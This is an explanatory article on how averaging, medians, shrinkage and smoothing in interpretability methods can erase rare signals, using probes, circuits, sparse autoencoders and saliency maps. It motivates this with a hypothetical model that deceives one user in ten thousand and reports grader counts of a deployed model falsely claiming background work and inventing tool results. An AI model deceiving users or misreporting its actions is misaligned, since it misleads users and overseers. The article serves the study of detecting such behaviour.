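# When lower variance in an interpretability method hides the real signal

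## What makes an interpretability result vary?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words). It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers to predict the next token. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the computation that training produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives safety as a main reason for looking inside, because tests of outputs alone can miss a model that hides its intentions.

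Interpretability results often change when researchers repeat a measurement with a new random seed, a new sample of prompts or a retrained model. Researchers usually respond by averaging, smoothing, regularizing (adding a penalty or limit that favours simpler or smaller estimates), or keeping only the results that reproduce. These steps reduce noise, but they may also discard some evidence of what the model does.

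Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of ten thousand, and an internal quantity linked to the deception is 10 in that conversation and 0 in all the others. An analyst can measure this quantity only with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are normally distributed, one reading per conversation isn't enough to identify the deceptive one, because roughly 230 of the harmless conversations will also give readings of 10 or more. Averaging twenty-five independent readings of each conversation reduces the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 1, which puts the deceptive conversation ten standard deviations above the rest. Averaging one reading from each of the ten thousand conversations reduces it much further, to 0.05, but the result estimates the mean over all conversations, which is only 0.001. The analyst gets a steady number close to zero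 and can't tell from it that the model ever deceived anyone.

Rates of this order do occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a grader model to count misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking falsely told users that it was working in the background in 8.3 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 12,000. It misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000. The grader worked from the responses and the model's written reasoning, so the counts don't measure anything about activations. They also don't cover the rarest behaviours. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the same work, puts the limit of the forecasting method at about one message in 200,000.

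### What the methods measure

An attribution method scores each part of the input, or each internal component, by how much it contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the simplest score is the gradient ∇f(x), which measures how fast the classifier's output f for a class changes as each pixel of the image x changes. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studies SmoothGrad, a popular refinement that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, E[∇f(x + z)], where z is random Gaussian noise. Integrated Gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

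A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. Barez and colleagues give the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers regularize a probe by penalizing large weights, and they average when they pool the scores of many tokens into one score for a whole conversation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

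A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as to make it more honest or less flattering. In a common method, they collect activations from examples that show the behaviour and examples that lack it, then subtract one mean from the other. The vector is therefore already a difference of averages before any further smoothing.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. To find one, they run the model on a prompt, replace one component's value with its value on an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. They average this score over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the whole procedure as a statistical problem, and much of its vocabulary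 also applies to the other methods.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features and allows at most 50 to be active at a time, which is a form of regularization. The training objective also averages the reconstruction error over many tokens, so a feature that helps often counts for more than an equally strong one that helps rarely.

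### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

Let θ stand for the quantity an analyst wants to know and θ̂ for the estimate. The estimate differs from run to run around an average, E[θ̂]. Bias is the gap between that average and the truth, E[θ̂] − θ. Variance is the expected squared distance between a single estimate and the average estimate. If the analyst checks the estimate against a fresh observation Y = θ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error is

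E[(Y − θ̂)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + Var(θ̂) + σ²

We can derive this by splitting the error Y − θ̂ into three parts, ε, θ − E[θ̂] and E[θ̂] − θ̂, then squaring their sum and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the fresh noise ε is independent of the estimate and the estimate's deviations from its own mean average to zero. The remaining terms are the squared bias, the estimator's variance and the noise variance σ², which no choice of estimator can lower.

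A biased estimate can have a smaller expected squared error than an unbiased one. Suppose the true score is 2, the raw reading is unbiased with variance 4, and the irreducible noise is 1. The raw reading has an expected squared error of 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. If the analyst halves every reading, the average falls to 1, so the squared bias is 1. The variance falls to a quarter of 4, which is also 1, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Halving is a crude form of shrinkage, which means pulling estimates towards zero or a common value. It reduces the error only when the true score is small enough relative to the spread of the readings. With a true score of 6, the same halving raises the error from 5 to 11.

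Statisticians have good reasons to accept bias in this way. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen et al., 2026) describes how many classical methods became unstable once datasets had about as many features as observations, or more, and how assumptions of simple structure, such as sparsity, made inference possible again. Shrinkage and regularization spread for that reason. Interpretability researchers face a similar excess of unknowns. Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 possible connections for a circuit search to score. The paper also cautions that a method can produce good estimates but poor measures of their uncertainty, and this applies to interpretability too.

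### Where the variance comes from

The formula above has a single term for variance, but a spread of interpretability scores can have several causes. Write ŝ for the measured score on input x in trained model m, and s for the average of that score over repeated measurements of the same input in the same model. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

Var(ŝ) = E[Var(ŝ | x, m)] + E[Var(s | m)] + Var(E[s | m])

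The first term on the right is estimator noise, the scatter that remains when the input and model stay fixed. The next is input variation, which arises because the model computes different things on different inputs. The last is variation between separately trained models. If the method is biased, s itself is wrong, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the error.

Estimator noise can come from changing the hardware or retraining the instrument. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests detectors for interventions that produce the expected output by an abnormal internal route. Running the same code on a different graphics processor changed several of the paper's AUROC values by up to 0.21. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) For retraining, Chen and colleagues cite work by Paulo and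 Belrose in which SAEs trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features, although the model under study had not changed.

Input variation is harder to see, because an approximate method mixes it with error. Méloux and colleagues avoided this by computing the patching score of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, prompt by prompt, on two standard tasks: choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and naming a year later than a given one. The scores still varied across prompts, often with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 0.5. None of this variation is approximation error, though some of it reflects the choice of altered prompt.

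They then repeated the exercise with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies a gradient by the change in activation. The standard deviation now often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues call the extra variation approximation noise, but repeated runs on the same pair of prompts would not average the error away, because it is essentially the same each time.

Chen and colleagues measured variation between trained models directly by fine-tuning the same 1.7-billion-parameter model several times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, and mapping which SAE features were active together. On a scale where 0 means identical maps and 1 means no shared links, two reruns lay 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the fine-tuned models lay 0.057 to 0.061 from the original. Changing the seed alone therefore produced a difference more than half as large as the apparent effect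 of fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reports large variation between training runs, though in benchmark scores rather than interpretability results. Drawing a different 1,000 test questions would move a score by about 3.4 percentage points either way, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

A result that varies little in one respect can still vary a lot in another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines probes for whether a model's answer is correct. The standard deviation of the probes' AUROC across random seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but it rose to about 0.20 for two models when the probes had to transfer to a different dataset.

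### The average conversation and the single one

Bias has no meaning until the analyst names a target, and interpretability has at least two. Méloux and colleagues write the score of a component e on a prompt x, with altered prompt x′, as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here M(x) is the component's value on the prompt x, and Y(x, M) is the model's output measure on x when the component has the value M. A researcher can compute S(e, x, x′) exactly for a fixed pair of prompts, but the target of a circuit search is the population mean μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)] over all the prompts that represent a task.

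In the deception example, S is 10 in one conversation and 0 in the other 9,999, so μ is 0.001. If an analyst reports zero for every conversation, the squared error is one millionth as an estimate of μ but 100 as an estimate of S in the deceptive conversation. The report has no variance, and its bias as an estimate of μ is negligible. It would serve someone who wants to know how the model usually works well enough, but would badly mislead someone investigating the deceptive conversation.

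Ye and Farnia make a similar distinction for image classifiers. A developer debugging one misclassified image needs a map that closely reflects what that particular network did, including its quirks. A scientist using networks to discover, for example, which region of a retinal photograph indicates anaemia needs a map that would stay similar if the network were retrained on new data. Smoothing helps the scientist but makes the map somewhat less useful to the developer.

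Some apparent instability arises because researchers change what they are measuring without saying so. In one comparison on a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues took the median of scores over prompts instead of their sum, and also changed the patching method. The overlap with the reference circuit fell to 0.086, where 1 means identical connections, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the median and the sum measure different things, since a component with no effect on more than half of the prompts has a median score of zero, however strongly it affects the rest.

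### The claim and the case against it

A step that lowers the variance of an interpretability result may also remove a real but rare computation, yet the result will look more trustworthy. This matters to safety only if the model uses a distinctive internal computation when it deceives and the step operates across inputs where the model seldom deceives. No experiment has yet tested the whole argument on a known deceptive computation. The exact scores of Méloux and colleagues support one part of it by showing that some of the variation comes from the model itself. But their tasks were routine grammar and number problems, so extending the finding to rare deception is an inference.

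The opposing view, that unstable results are mostly error and researchers should stabilize or drop them, has considerable evidence behind it. When Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts at random from the same dataset and searched for circuits again, the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of their combined connections. These circuits also matched the model less accurately, with outputs that differed from the model's 44% of the time, compared with 15% for the steadier circuits found under paraphrased prompts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy that had no training. A large share of features reproduced across seeds in the real model, but that share fell sharply in the random one. Reproducibility therefore tracked whether the model had learned anything, while even features that did not reproduce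 could have plausible explanations.

Chen and colleagues counted how many of four preference-trained models differed from the original by more than reruns differed from one another. The count rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training lengthened, so longer training seemed to have a larger effect. When they rebuilt all the maps on one type of graphics processor, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew that interpretation. An analyst who defends every irregular result as a possible rare signal would have kept the original interpretation.

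The two views differ on how to treat variation across inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future algorithms penalize connections whose scores vary across the dataset, and that researchers replace plain means with shrinkage or robust statistics. Yet the component in the deception example, measured exactly and without noise, has a coefficient of variation of about 100, roughly 200 times the typical value in Méloux and colleagues' exact scores. Ranking by mean score would already discard it, and a penalty on variation relative to the mean would rank it even lower. Méloux and colleagues also call for work that separates the observed variance into estimator error and true fluctuation in the mechanism. Without that separation, a penalty on total variance would penalize true fluctuation along with estimator error.

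## When does averaging or shrinking erase a rare signal?

How much of a rare signal survives variance reduction depends on the calculation used. Averaging can dilute or cancel the signal, trimming can discard it, and shrinkage can reduce it until it looks negligible. Under other conditions, each of these methods is the right choice, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Dilution

Suppose a probe gives one score to each of the n tokens in a conversation. On ordinary tokens the score is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a deceptive conversation, k of the tokens carry an extra shift of m. The shift raises the mean score by km/n, and if the noise is independent from token to token, the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio of the mean is therefore

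(km/n) ÷ (1/√n) = km/√n

On a single affected token the ratio is m. Averaging raises it if more than √n tokens carry the signal (k > √n) and lowers it if fewer do.

If ten of 1,000 tokens carry a shift of 4, the ratio for the mean is 40/31.6, or about 1.26. To hold the false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations flagged) at 1%, the analyst must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above zero. A deceptive conversation exceeds that threshold with probability 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.26), or about 14%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

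An analyst who uses the highest token score instead needs a threshold of about 4.26, because 1,000 noise scores all stay below that level 99% of the time. Each of the ten affected tokens exceeds it with probability 0.40, so the maximum misses a deceptive conversation with probability 0.60^10, or less than 1%, and detects about 99% of them. If the same ten tokens are in a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the mean detects about 3% and the maximum about 92%.

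A weak signal on every token reverses the result. With a shift of 0.15 on all 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the mean is 0.15 × √1,000, or 4.7, and the mean detects about 99% of cases. The maximum detects about 2%, because such a small shift hardly changes the chance that any one token exceeds 4.26.

These figures assume that noise is independent across tokens, but real scores are usually correlated because a language model computes each token's activations partly from earlier tokens. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n instead of 1/n. Over 1,000 tokens, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation of the mean. The mean then detects about 19% of cases with the weak shift everywhere and about 3% of cases with ten strong tokens, while the maximum still detects about 99% of the cases with ten strong tokens.

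Correlated noise can also make sparse signals easier to detect. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, proved that independent noise is the hardest case if the analyst knows the correlations and uses them. In the extreme case, the noise is the same at every location and the analyst can subtract it. In the probe example, the correlation comes from a random offset shared by the whole conversation. Subtracting the conversation's average score would remove most of that offset and leave ten strong tokens visible, but it would also remove a shift shared by all 1,000 tokens.

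### Cancellation

Even a common, strong signal can average to zero if its effects differ in sign. Suppose a component raises the probability of a false answer by 3 units on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The mean effect is 0, the same as for a component that does nothing. The mean square is 9, because squaring removes the signs. Some attribution methods average squared gradients for this reason.

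Squaring makes weak shifts harder to detect, because small effects become very small once squared and noise has a positive mean square too. With unit noise, the analyst has to compare the result with 1 instead of 0. The mean square detects only about 3% of cases with the weak shift on every token. But if five of the ten affected tokens in the earlier conversation shift by +4 and the other five by −4, the shifts cancel in the mean. The mean then detects 1% of cases, no better than its false-positive rate, while the mean square detects about 85%.

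Geneticists face this choice when they test whether the rare variants in a gene affect a disease. A burden test adds up the variants' effects, and *Rare variant analysis of blood pressure phenotypes* explains that it loses power when some variants raise the risk and others protect. The alternative is a sum of squares, which *Genetics in parkinson's disease* gives as

Q = Σ w_j² S_j²

where S_j is the association score of variant j and w_j is its weight. *RAREsim2*, a simulation study, compared the two. The burden test had more power when all the effects shared a direction, and the squared test had substantially more when they opposed each other.

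Even when all the real effects pointed the same way, the burden test needed a larger proportion of variants with real effects to outperform the squared test. If the squared test does better, that doesn't prove the effects have opposite signs, because variants with no effect can also dilute the burden test's sum. A third test combines the two statistics as (1 − a) × squared + a × summed. *Progress in methods for rare variant association* describes a as a weight from 0, which gives the squared test, to 1, which gives the burden test. The combined test kept high power in every scenario that *RAREsim2* simulated.

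### Medians and trimmed means

A median ignores how far extreme readings lie from the middle, and a trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings before averaging the rest. Both are designed to keep a few extreme readings from affecting the result, so they can erase a rare signal. If 990 tokens score 0 and ten score 4, with no noise, the mean is 0.04, but the median is 0 and so is the mean after trimming 5% from each end. Raising the ten scores to 4,000 would raise the mean to 40 and leave the other two at 0.

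Statisticians value this insensitivity because extreme readings are often faults. If a software error produced the ten large scores, the median would be right and the mean badly wrong. But the median is insensitive to extreme readings whether they are faults or signals, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as a second measurement of the same tokens, to tell which they are.

For 1,000 tokens with independent normal noise and a 1% false-positive rate, the four statistics detect these shares of deceptive conversations:

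| Statistic | +4 on ten tokens | +4 on five, −4 on five | +0.15 on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 1% | 99% |
| Median | 2% | 1% | 93% |
| Mean square | 85% | 85% | 3% |
| Maximum | 99% | 92% | 2% |

### Sparse and dense signals

The factor √n in the dilution formula is also a threshold in the general theory of detection. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, asked which test best detects that any of n possible effects is real, when about n^(1−β) of them are. They allowed effects of either sign, so they used a sum of squares instead of the mean. The sum of squares is close to the best possible test when β is at most 1/2, so that at least about √n effects are real. When β is 3/4 or more, so that at most about n^(1/4) are real, the best test uses the largest reading. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, both tests fall short of the best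 and sometimes have no power.

To be detected among n readings, a single real effect must be on the order of n^(1/4) standard deviations if the test uses the sum of squares, but only about √(2 log n) if it uses the maximum. With a million readings, and ignoring constant factors, those thresholds are 32 and 5.3 standard deviations.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test that also covers the middle range. They took the idea from a story told by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, and Donoho and Jin extended this to many significance levels at once:

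HC = max over α of √n (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here F(α) is the share of readings that are significant at level α, and α ranges from 0 to a limit such as 1/2. The fraction measures the excess of significant readings in standard deviations, and the test uses the largest such excess.

Suppose that 1,000 readings in a million carry a shift of 2. At a 1% false-positive rate, the mean detects this about 37% of the time and the maximum about 15%. Counting the readings above 3.5 works better. Noise alone produces about 233, with a standard deviation of 15, and the shifted readings add about 67, an excess of more than four standard deviations. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated this case 100 times with the signal and 100 times without it, and the two sets of higher-criticism scores were well separated. For weak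 signals, the best threshold is near twice the shift, where few shifted readings remain but noise readings have fallen off even more.

Some signals are beyond any test. In the 2004 paper a fraction n^(−β) of the readings carries a shift of √(2r log n), and the signal is detectable for large n only if r exceeds

- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

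Below this boundary, the false-positive and false-negative rates of every test add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without needing the values of β or r. The maximum works only when r is above (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β, so it is as good as any test for very sparse signals and worse for less sparse ones. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so it dilutes a rare signal as the mean does, and it fails at every β above 1/2 for shifts up to √(2 log n).

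In small samples, the smallest p-value can dominate the higher criticism score by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend leaving out p-values below 1/n. For 1,000 readings, this lowers the 1% critical value from about 10 to 3.95. In the conversation with ten strong tokens, the expected excess above a score of 3 is about seven standard deviations, well over 3.95. With the weak shift on every token, the expected excess peaks at about 3.8 standard deviations, so the test would miss many cases that the mean detects.

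The test also depends on knowing how the noise is distributed. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia. The probability of getting so high a score by chance was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal noise, but about 0.01 when they estimated the noise by shuffling the data. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) leaves open whether any adaptation of higher criticism is optimal for readings that are vectors instead of single numbers. Activations are vectors, although a probe reduces each one to a single number. A high test score shows that some readings carry a signal, but not which ones.

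### Ridge regression and rare features

Shrinkage can hide a rare signal even when no one averages across inputs. Ridge regression chooses coefficients that minimize the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Consider a feature that is present in a fraction p of n examples, coded x = 1 when present and x = 0 otherwise, with a true coefficient w and no noise, so that y = wx. The ridge estimate b minimizes

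Σ(y_i − b x_i)² + λb²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = Σx_i y_i / (Σx_i² + λ). The feature is present in np examples, so Σx_i² = np and Σx_i y_i = npw, and therefore

b = w × np/(np + λ)

The penalty has the same effect as adding λ imaginary examples in which the feature is present and the outcome is zero. With 10,000 examples and λ = 100, a feature present in half of them keeps 5,000/5,100 of its coefficient, or 0.98. A feature present in one example in a thousand keeps 10/110, or 0.09. Even if both features have the same true effect, ranking them by coefficient size would put the common one far ahead.

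The result changes if the analyst first rescales the features. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) analyses this for uncorrelated binary features. Centring a feature, by subtracting its mean, replaces np in the formula with np(1 − p), which makes little difference when p is small. Also dividing by the standard deviation has a much larger effect, because a rare feature has a small standard deviation. The division makes the feature's values larger, so a smaller coefficient produces the same prediction at a lower penalty. Converted back to the original units, the estimate is w × n/(n + λ), which in the example is 0.99 of the true coefficient, however rare the feature is.

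Rescaling also raises the variance. If each outcome has unit noise, the estimate for the feature present in ten examples has a standard deviation of about 0.03 without rescaling and 0.31 with it. Rescaling is still clearly better when the true coefficient is 2, because it cuts the expected squared error from 3.3 to 0.1. But when the true coefficient is 0.2, rescaling raises the error from 0.03 to 0.1, because the heavy shrinkage was removing mostly noise.

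When a feature is uncorrelated with the others, ridge regression shrinks its signal and noise by the same factor, so the ratio of its coefficient to the coefficient's standard deviation doesn't change. An analyst can therefore recover the signal by dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation. The signal is lost when someone ranks or discards features by their shrunken coefficients without this division, or when a probe uses the shrunken coefficients to score new conversations.

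The lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, can set a rare feature's coefficient to exactly zero. With 10,000 examples, a penalty of 100 and a true coefficient of 2, the lasso estimates the coefficient of a centred but unscaled feature as 1.96 if half of the examples have the feature, and as 0 if one in a thousand does. Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 features, 20 of which had real effects. Without scaling, the most unbalanced of the 20, which had the same value in 99% of examples, consistently received a coefficient of zero.

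Dividing each feature by its standard deviation only partly corrects the lasso's bias against rare features. Dividing by the variance removes the bias when there is no noise. With noise, it overcorrects, and the probability that the lasso selects a feature rises towards 1 as the feature becomes extremely rare, whether or not the feature has any effect. Larsson and Wallin suggest tuning the amount of scaling on data, but tuning for average prediction error would give little weight to a feature that matters in one example in a thousand.

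### James–Stein shrinkage and the unusual individual

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can lower total error whatever the true values are. Suppose an analyst has one reading x_i, with normal noise of variance 1, for each of N unknown quantities. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own reading. When N is at least 4, the following estimate has a smaller expected total squared error for every possible set of true values:

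x̄ + (1 − (N − 3)/V)(x_i − x̄), where V = Σ(x_i − x̄)²

Shrinking moves each reading towards the average x̄, and moves it further when the readings are close together, because noise then accounts for more of their spread.

Efron and Morris (1975) tested the rule on 18 baseball players in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used each player's first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict his batting average, the share of times at bat that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. The rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. It cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

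One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started with an average of .400, and the rule reduced his estimate to .290, but he batted .346 for the rest of the season. The guarantee covers only the total, and the expected squared error for one individual can be as much as about N/4 times that of the plain reading.

*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, shows that this was not due to chance in one season. It simulates 90 times at bat for each of the same players 1,000 times, treating their later averages as the truth. Shrinkage gave much lower total error but did worse for four players, the two with the highest true averages and the two with the lowest. All 1,000 shrunken estimates for Clemente fell below his true average, so repetition would not have exposed the error.

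Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move from its own reading. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, the largest possible expected squared error for one player falls from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the unadjusted reading. The limited rule keeps 80% of the unlimited rule's expected reduction in total error. Clemente's estimate became .351, close to the .346 he achieved.

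The limit can also do harm. Thurman Munson started the season batting .178 and hit .316 for the rest of it. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the limited version raised it only to .218. Under both rules, the prediction for him was the worst of the 18. A limit on shrinkage helps when an extreme reading comes from an extreme individual and hurts when it comes from bad luck. The textbook chapter suggests using outside knowledge to decide which is more likely. Anyone who followed baseball knew that Clemente had been among the best hitters for years and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary ones. An interpretability researcher rarely has such a record for a component that might operate only during deception.

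### When reducing variance is harmless or necessary

Averaging repeated readings of the same token can make a rare signal detectable without diluting it. If ten tokens in 1,000 are shifted by 2 standard deviations, the maximum score detects the signal in only about 12% of cases. Averaging four independent readings of each token halves the noise, so the same shift equals 4 standard deviations, and the maximum of the averaged scores detects it in 99% of cases. Averaging reduces only noise that changes between readings, so it doesn't remove most of the error in edge attribution patching.

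Averaging across tokens or prompts is safe when most of them carry the signal with the same sign, and necessary when the signal is too weak to see on any one of them, as with the shift of 0.15 on every token. An analyst who avoided averaging for fear of losing a rare signal would miss nearly all of those cases.

Shrinkage is hard to avoid when there are thousands of coefficients to estimate and most are near zero, because the largest unshrunken estimates are then mostly noise. It does little harm to a rare feature if λ is small compared with the number of examples that contain the feature. Otherwise, the analyst can rescale the features, limit the shrinkage or judge each coefficient against its own standard deviation. Averaging loses nothing if the signal is below the detection boundary, because no other test on the same readings would have found it.

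An analyst seldom knows in advance whether a signal is sparse or dense, but in the idealized example, using the mean and the maximum together works well for both. The analyst sets a threshold for each that gives a 0.5% false-positive rate, and flags a conversation if either threshold is exceeded. This keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 1%, and detects about 98% of the conversations with ten strong tokens and about 98% of those with the weak shift in every token.

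## Does smoothing an attribution map remove noise or evidence?

Let M_c(x) be the gradient of the classifier's score for class c with respect to each pixel of an image x. This gradient map, drawn as a heatmap, roughly follows the object but also has bright specks all over the picture.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the specks away. Their method makes n copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise z_i with standard deviation σ to each copy, and takes the mean of the copies' gradient maps:

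M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + z_i)

They express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. For Inception v3, the main classifier they tested, 10% to 20% worked well, though the best level differed between images. Using more than 50 copies changed the maps very little.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged by eye whether SmoothGrad worked well. They checked whether the highlights stayed on the object, and whether a map for "monkey" picked out the monkey and not a spoon in the same picture. They looked at 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the raw gradient. But even a perfectly accurate map would do badly on this test if the classifier relied on a watermark in the background.

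The SmoothGrad paper acknowledges that the scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, but suggests that the derivative more likely fluctuates over distances too small to matter. As evidence, the paper describes moving gradually from one image to a copy that people can't tell apart from the original. The gradient at a single pixel changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

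They also recommend capping extreme values, at about the 99th percentile, before drawing the map. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap they can leave the rest of the map almost black. In a 224 by 224 image, the cap gives the top 500 or so pixels the same brightness, so a viewer can't tell a pixel just above the cap from one with a gradient a hundred times larger. Capping changes only the picture, so an analyst who keeps the raw values can still compare those pixels.

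### What the average converges to

The raw gradient contains almost no estimator noise, because the same network and image give the same map every time, apart from rounding. SmoothGrad introduces randomness by adding noise to copies of the image, and averaging over more copies reduces that randomness. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use a standard inequality to calculate how many copies are needed for a given accuracy. If a pixel's gradients all lie within a range of width 1, 185 copies are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. Halving that error takes four times as many copies.

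That limit is not the raw gradient. Let f be the class score and f̃ its average over noisy copies, f̃(x) = E[f(x + z)]. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show, under mild conditions

∇f̃(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a smoother classifier than the one under study. A variant that averages absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed classifier. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove that the number of noisy copies of the input doesn't affect the limit. Only shrinking the noise's standard deviation, σ, towards zero recovers the original gradient.

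Suppose a class score depends on one pixel x, between 0 and 1, as f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x). The raw gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6. Gaussian smoothing multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2), so at σ = 0.15 it removes almost all of the cosine term and leaves a gradient of about 1 everywhere. For most purposes 1 is the better answer, because the score rises by about 1 over the whole range and the sine term never adds or subtracts more than 0.1. But if two classes' scores are less than 0.1 apart, the sine term can decide which class wins, and the smoothed map leaves it out.

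Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether the specks come from the network itself. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers trained networks that differed only in how much this corner was rounded, with ten random seeds on each of four datasets. On average, networks with sharper corners had gradient maps with more fine detail. The researchers also proved that when neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, as they are in images, fine detail in the gradient reflects sharp changes in the network's function.

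The specks are therefore at least partly a real property of the network, and smoothing them away creates what Mehrpanah and colleagues call an explanation gap between the map and the model. Their result doesn't show that the sharp changes affect the classification of any particular image, since the ripple in the example above is also real but usually makes no difference.

### Removing the important pixels and retraining

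If a map ranks pixels correctly, deleting the top ones should make images harder to classify. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test called remove-and-retrain. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map.

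Without retraining, a network may fail on images with blanked-out pixels simply because they look unlike the images it was trained on. When Hooker and colleagues blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the blanked images reached 63.5%.

They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet and two narrower datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. Each smoothed map combined 15 noisy estimates in one of three ways. Plain SmoothGrad takes their mean, SmoothGrad-Squared squares each estimate before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. With the top 90% of pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

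| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Single gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, which did worse than random ranking. Deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the bird classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random ranking by a wide margin, including on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to about 11% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10% with VarGrad.

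Although plain averaging was harmful in some cases, it clearly improved guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. When Hooker and colleagues combined the two, accuracy after removal fell from 59.8% to 47.7% on Birdsnap and from 75.7% to 69.2% on Food-101. The averaged version still did worse than random ranking at this level of removal.

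### Why squares and variances keep what the mean loses

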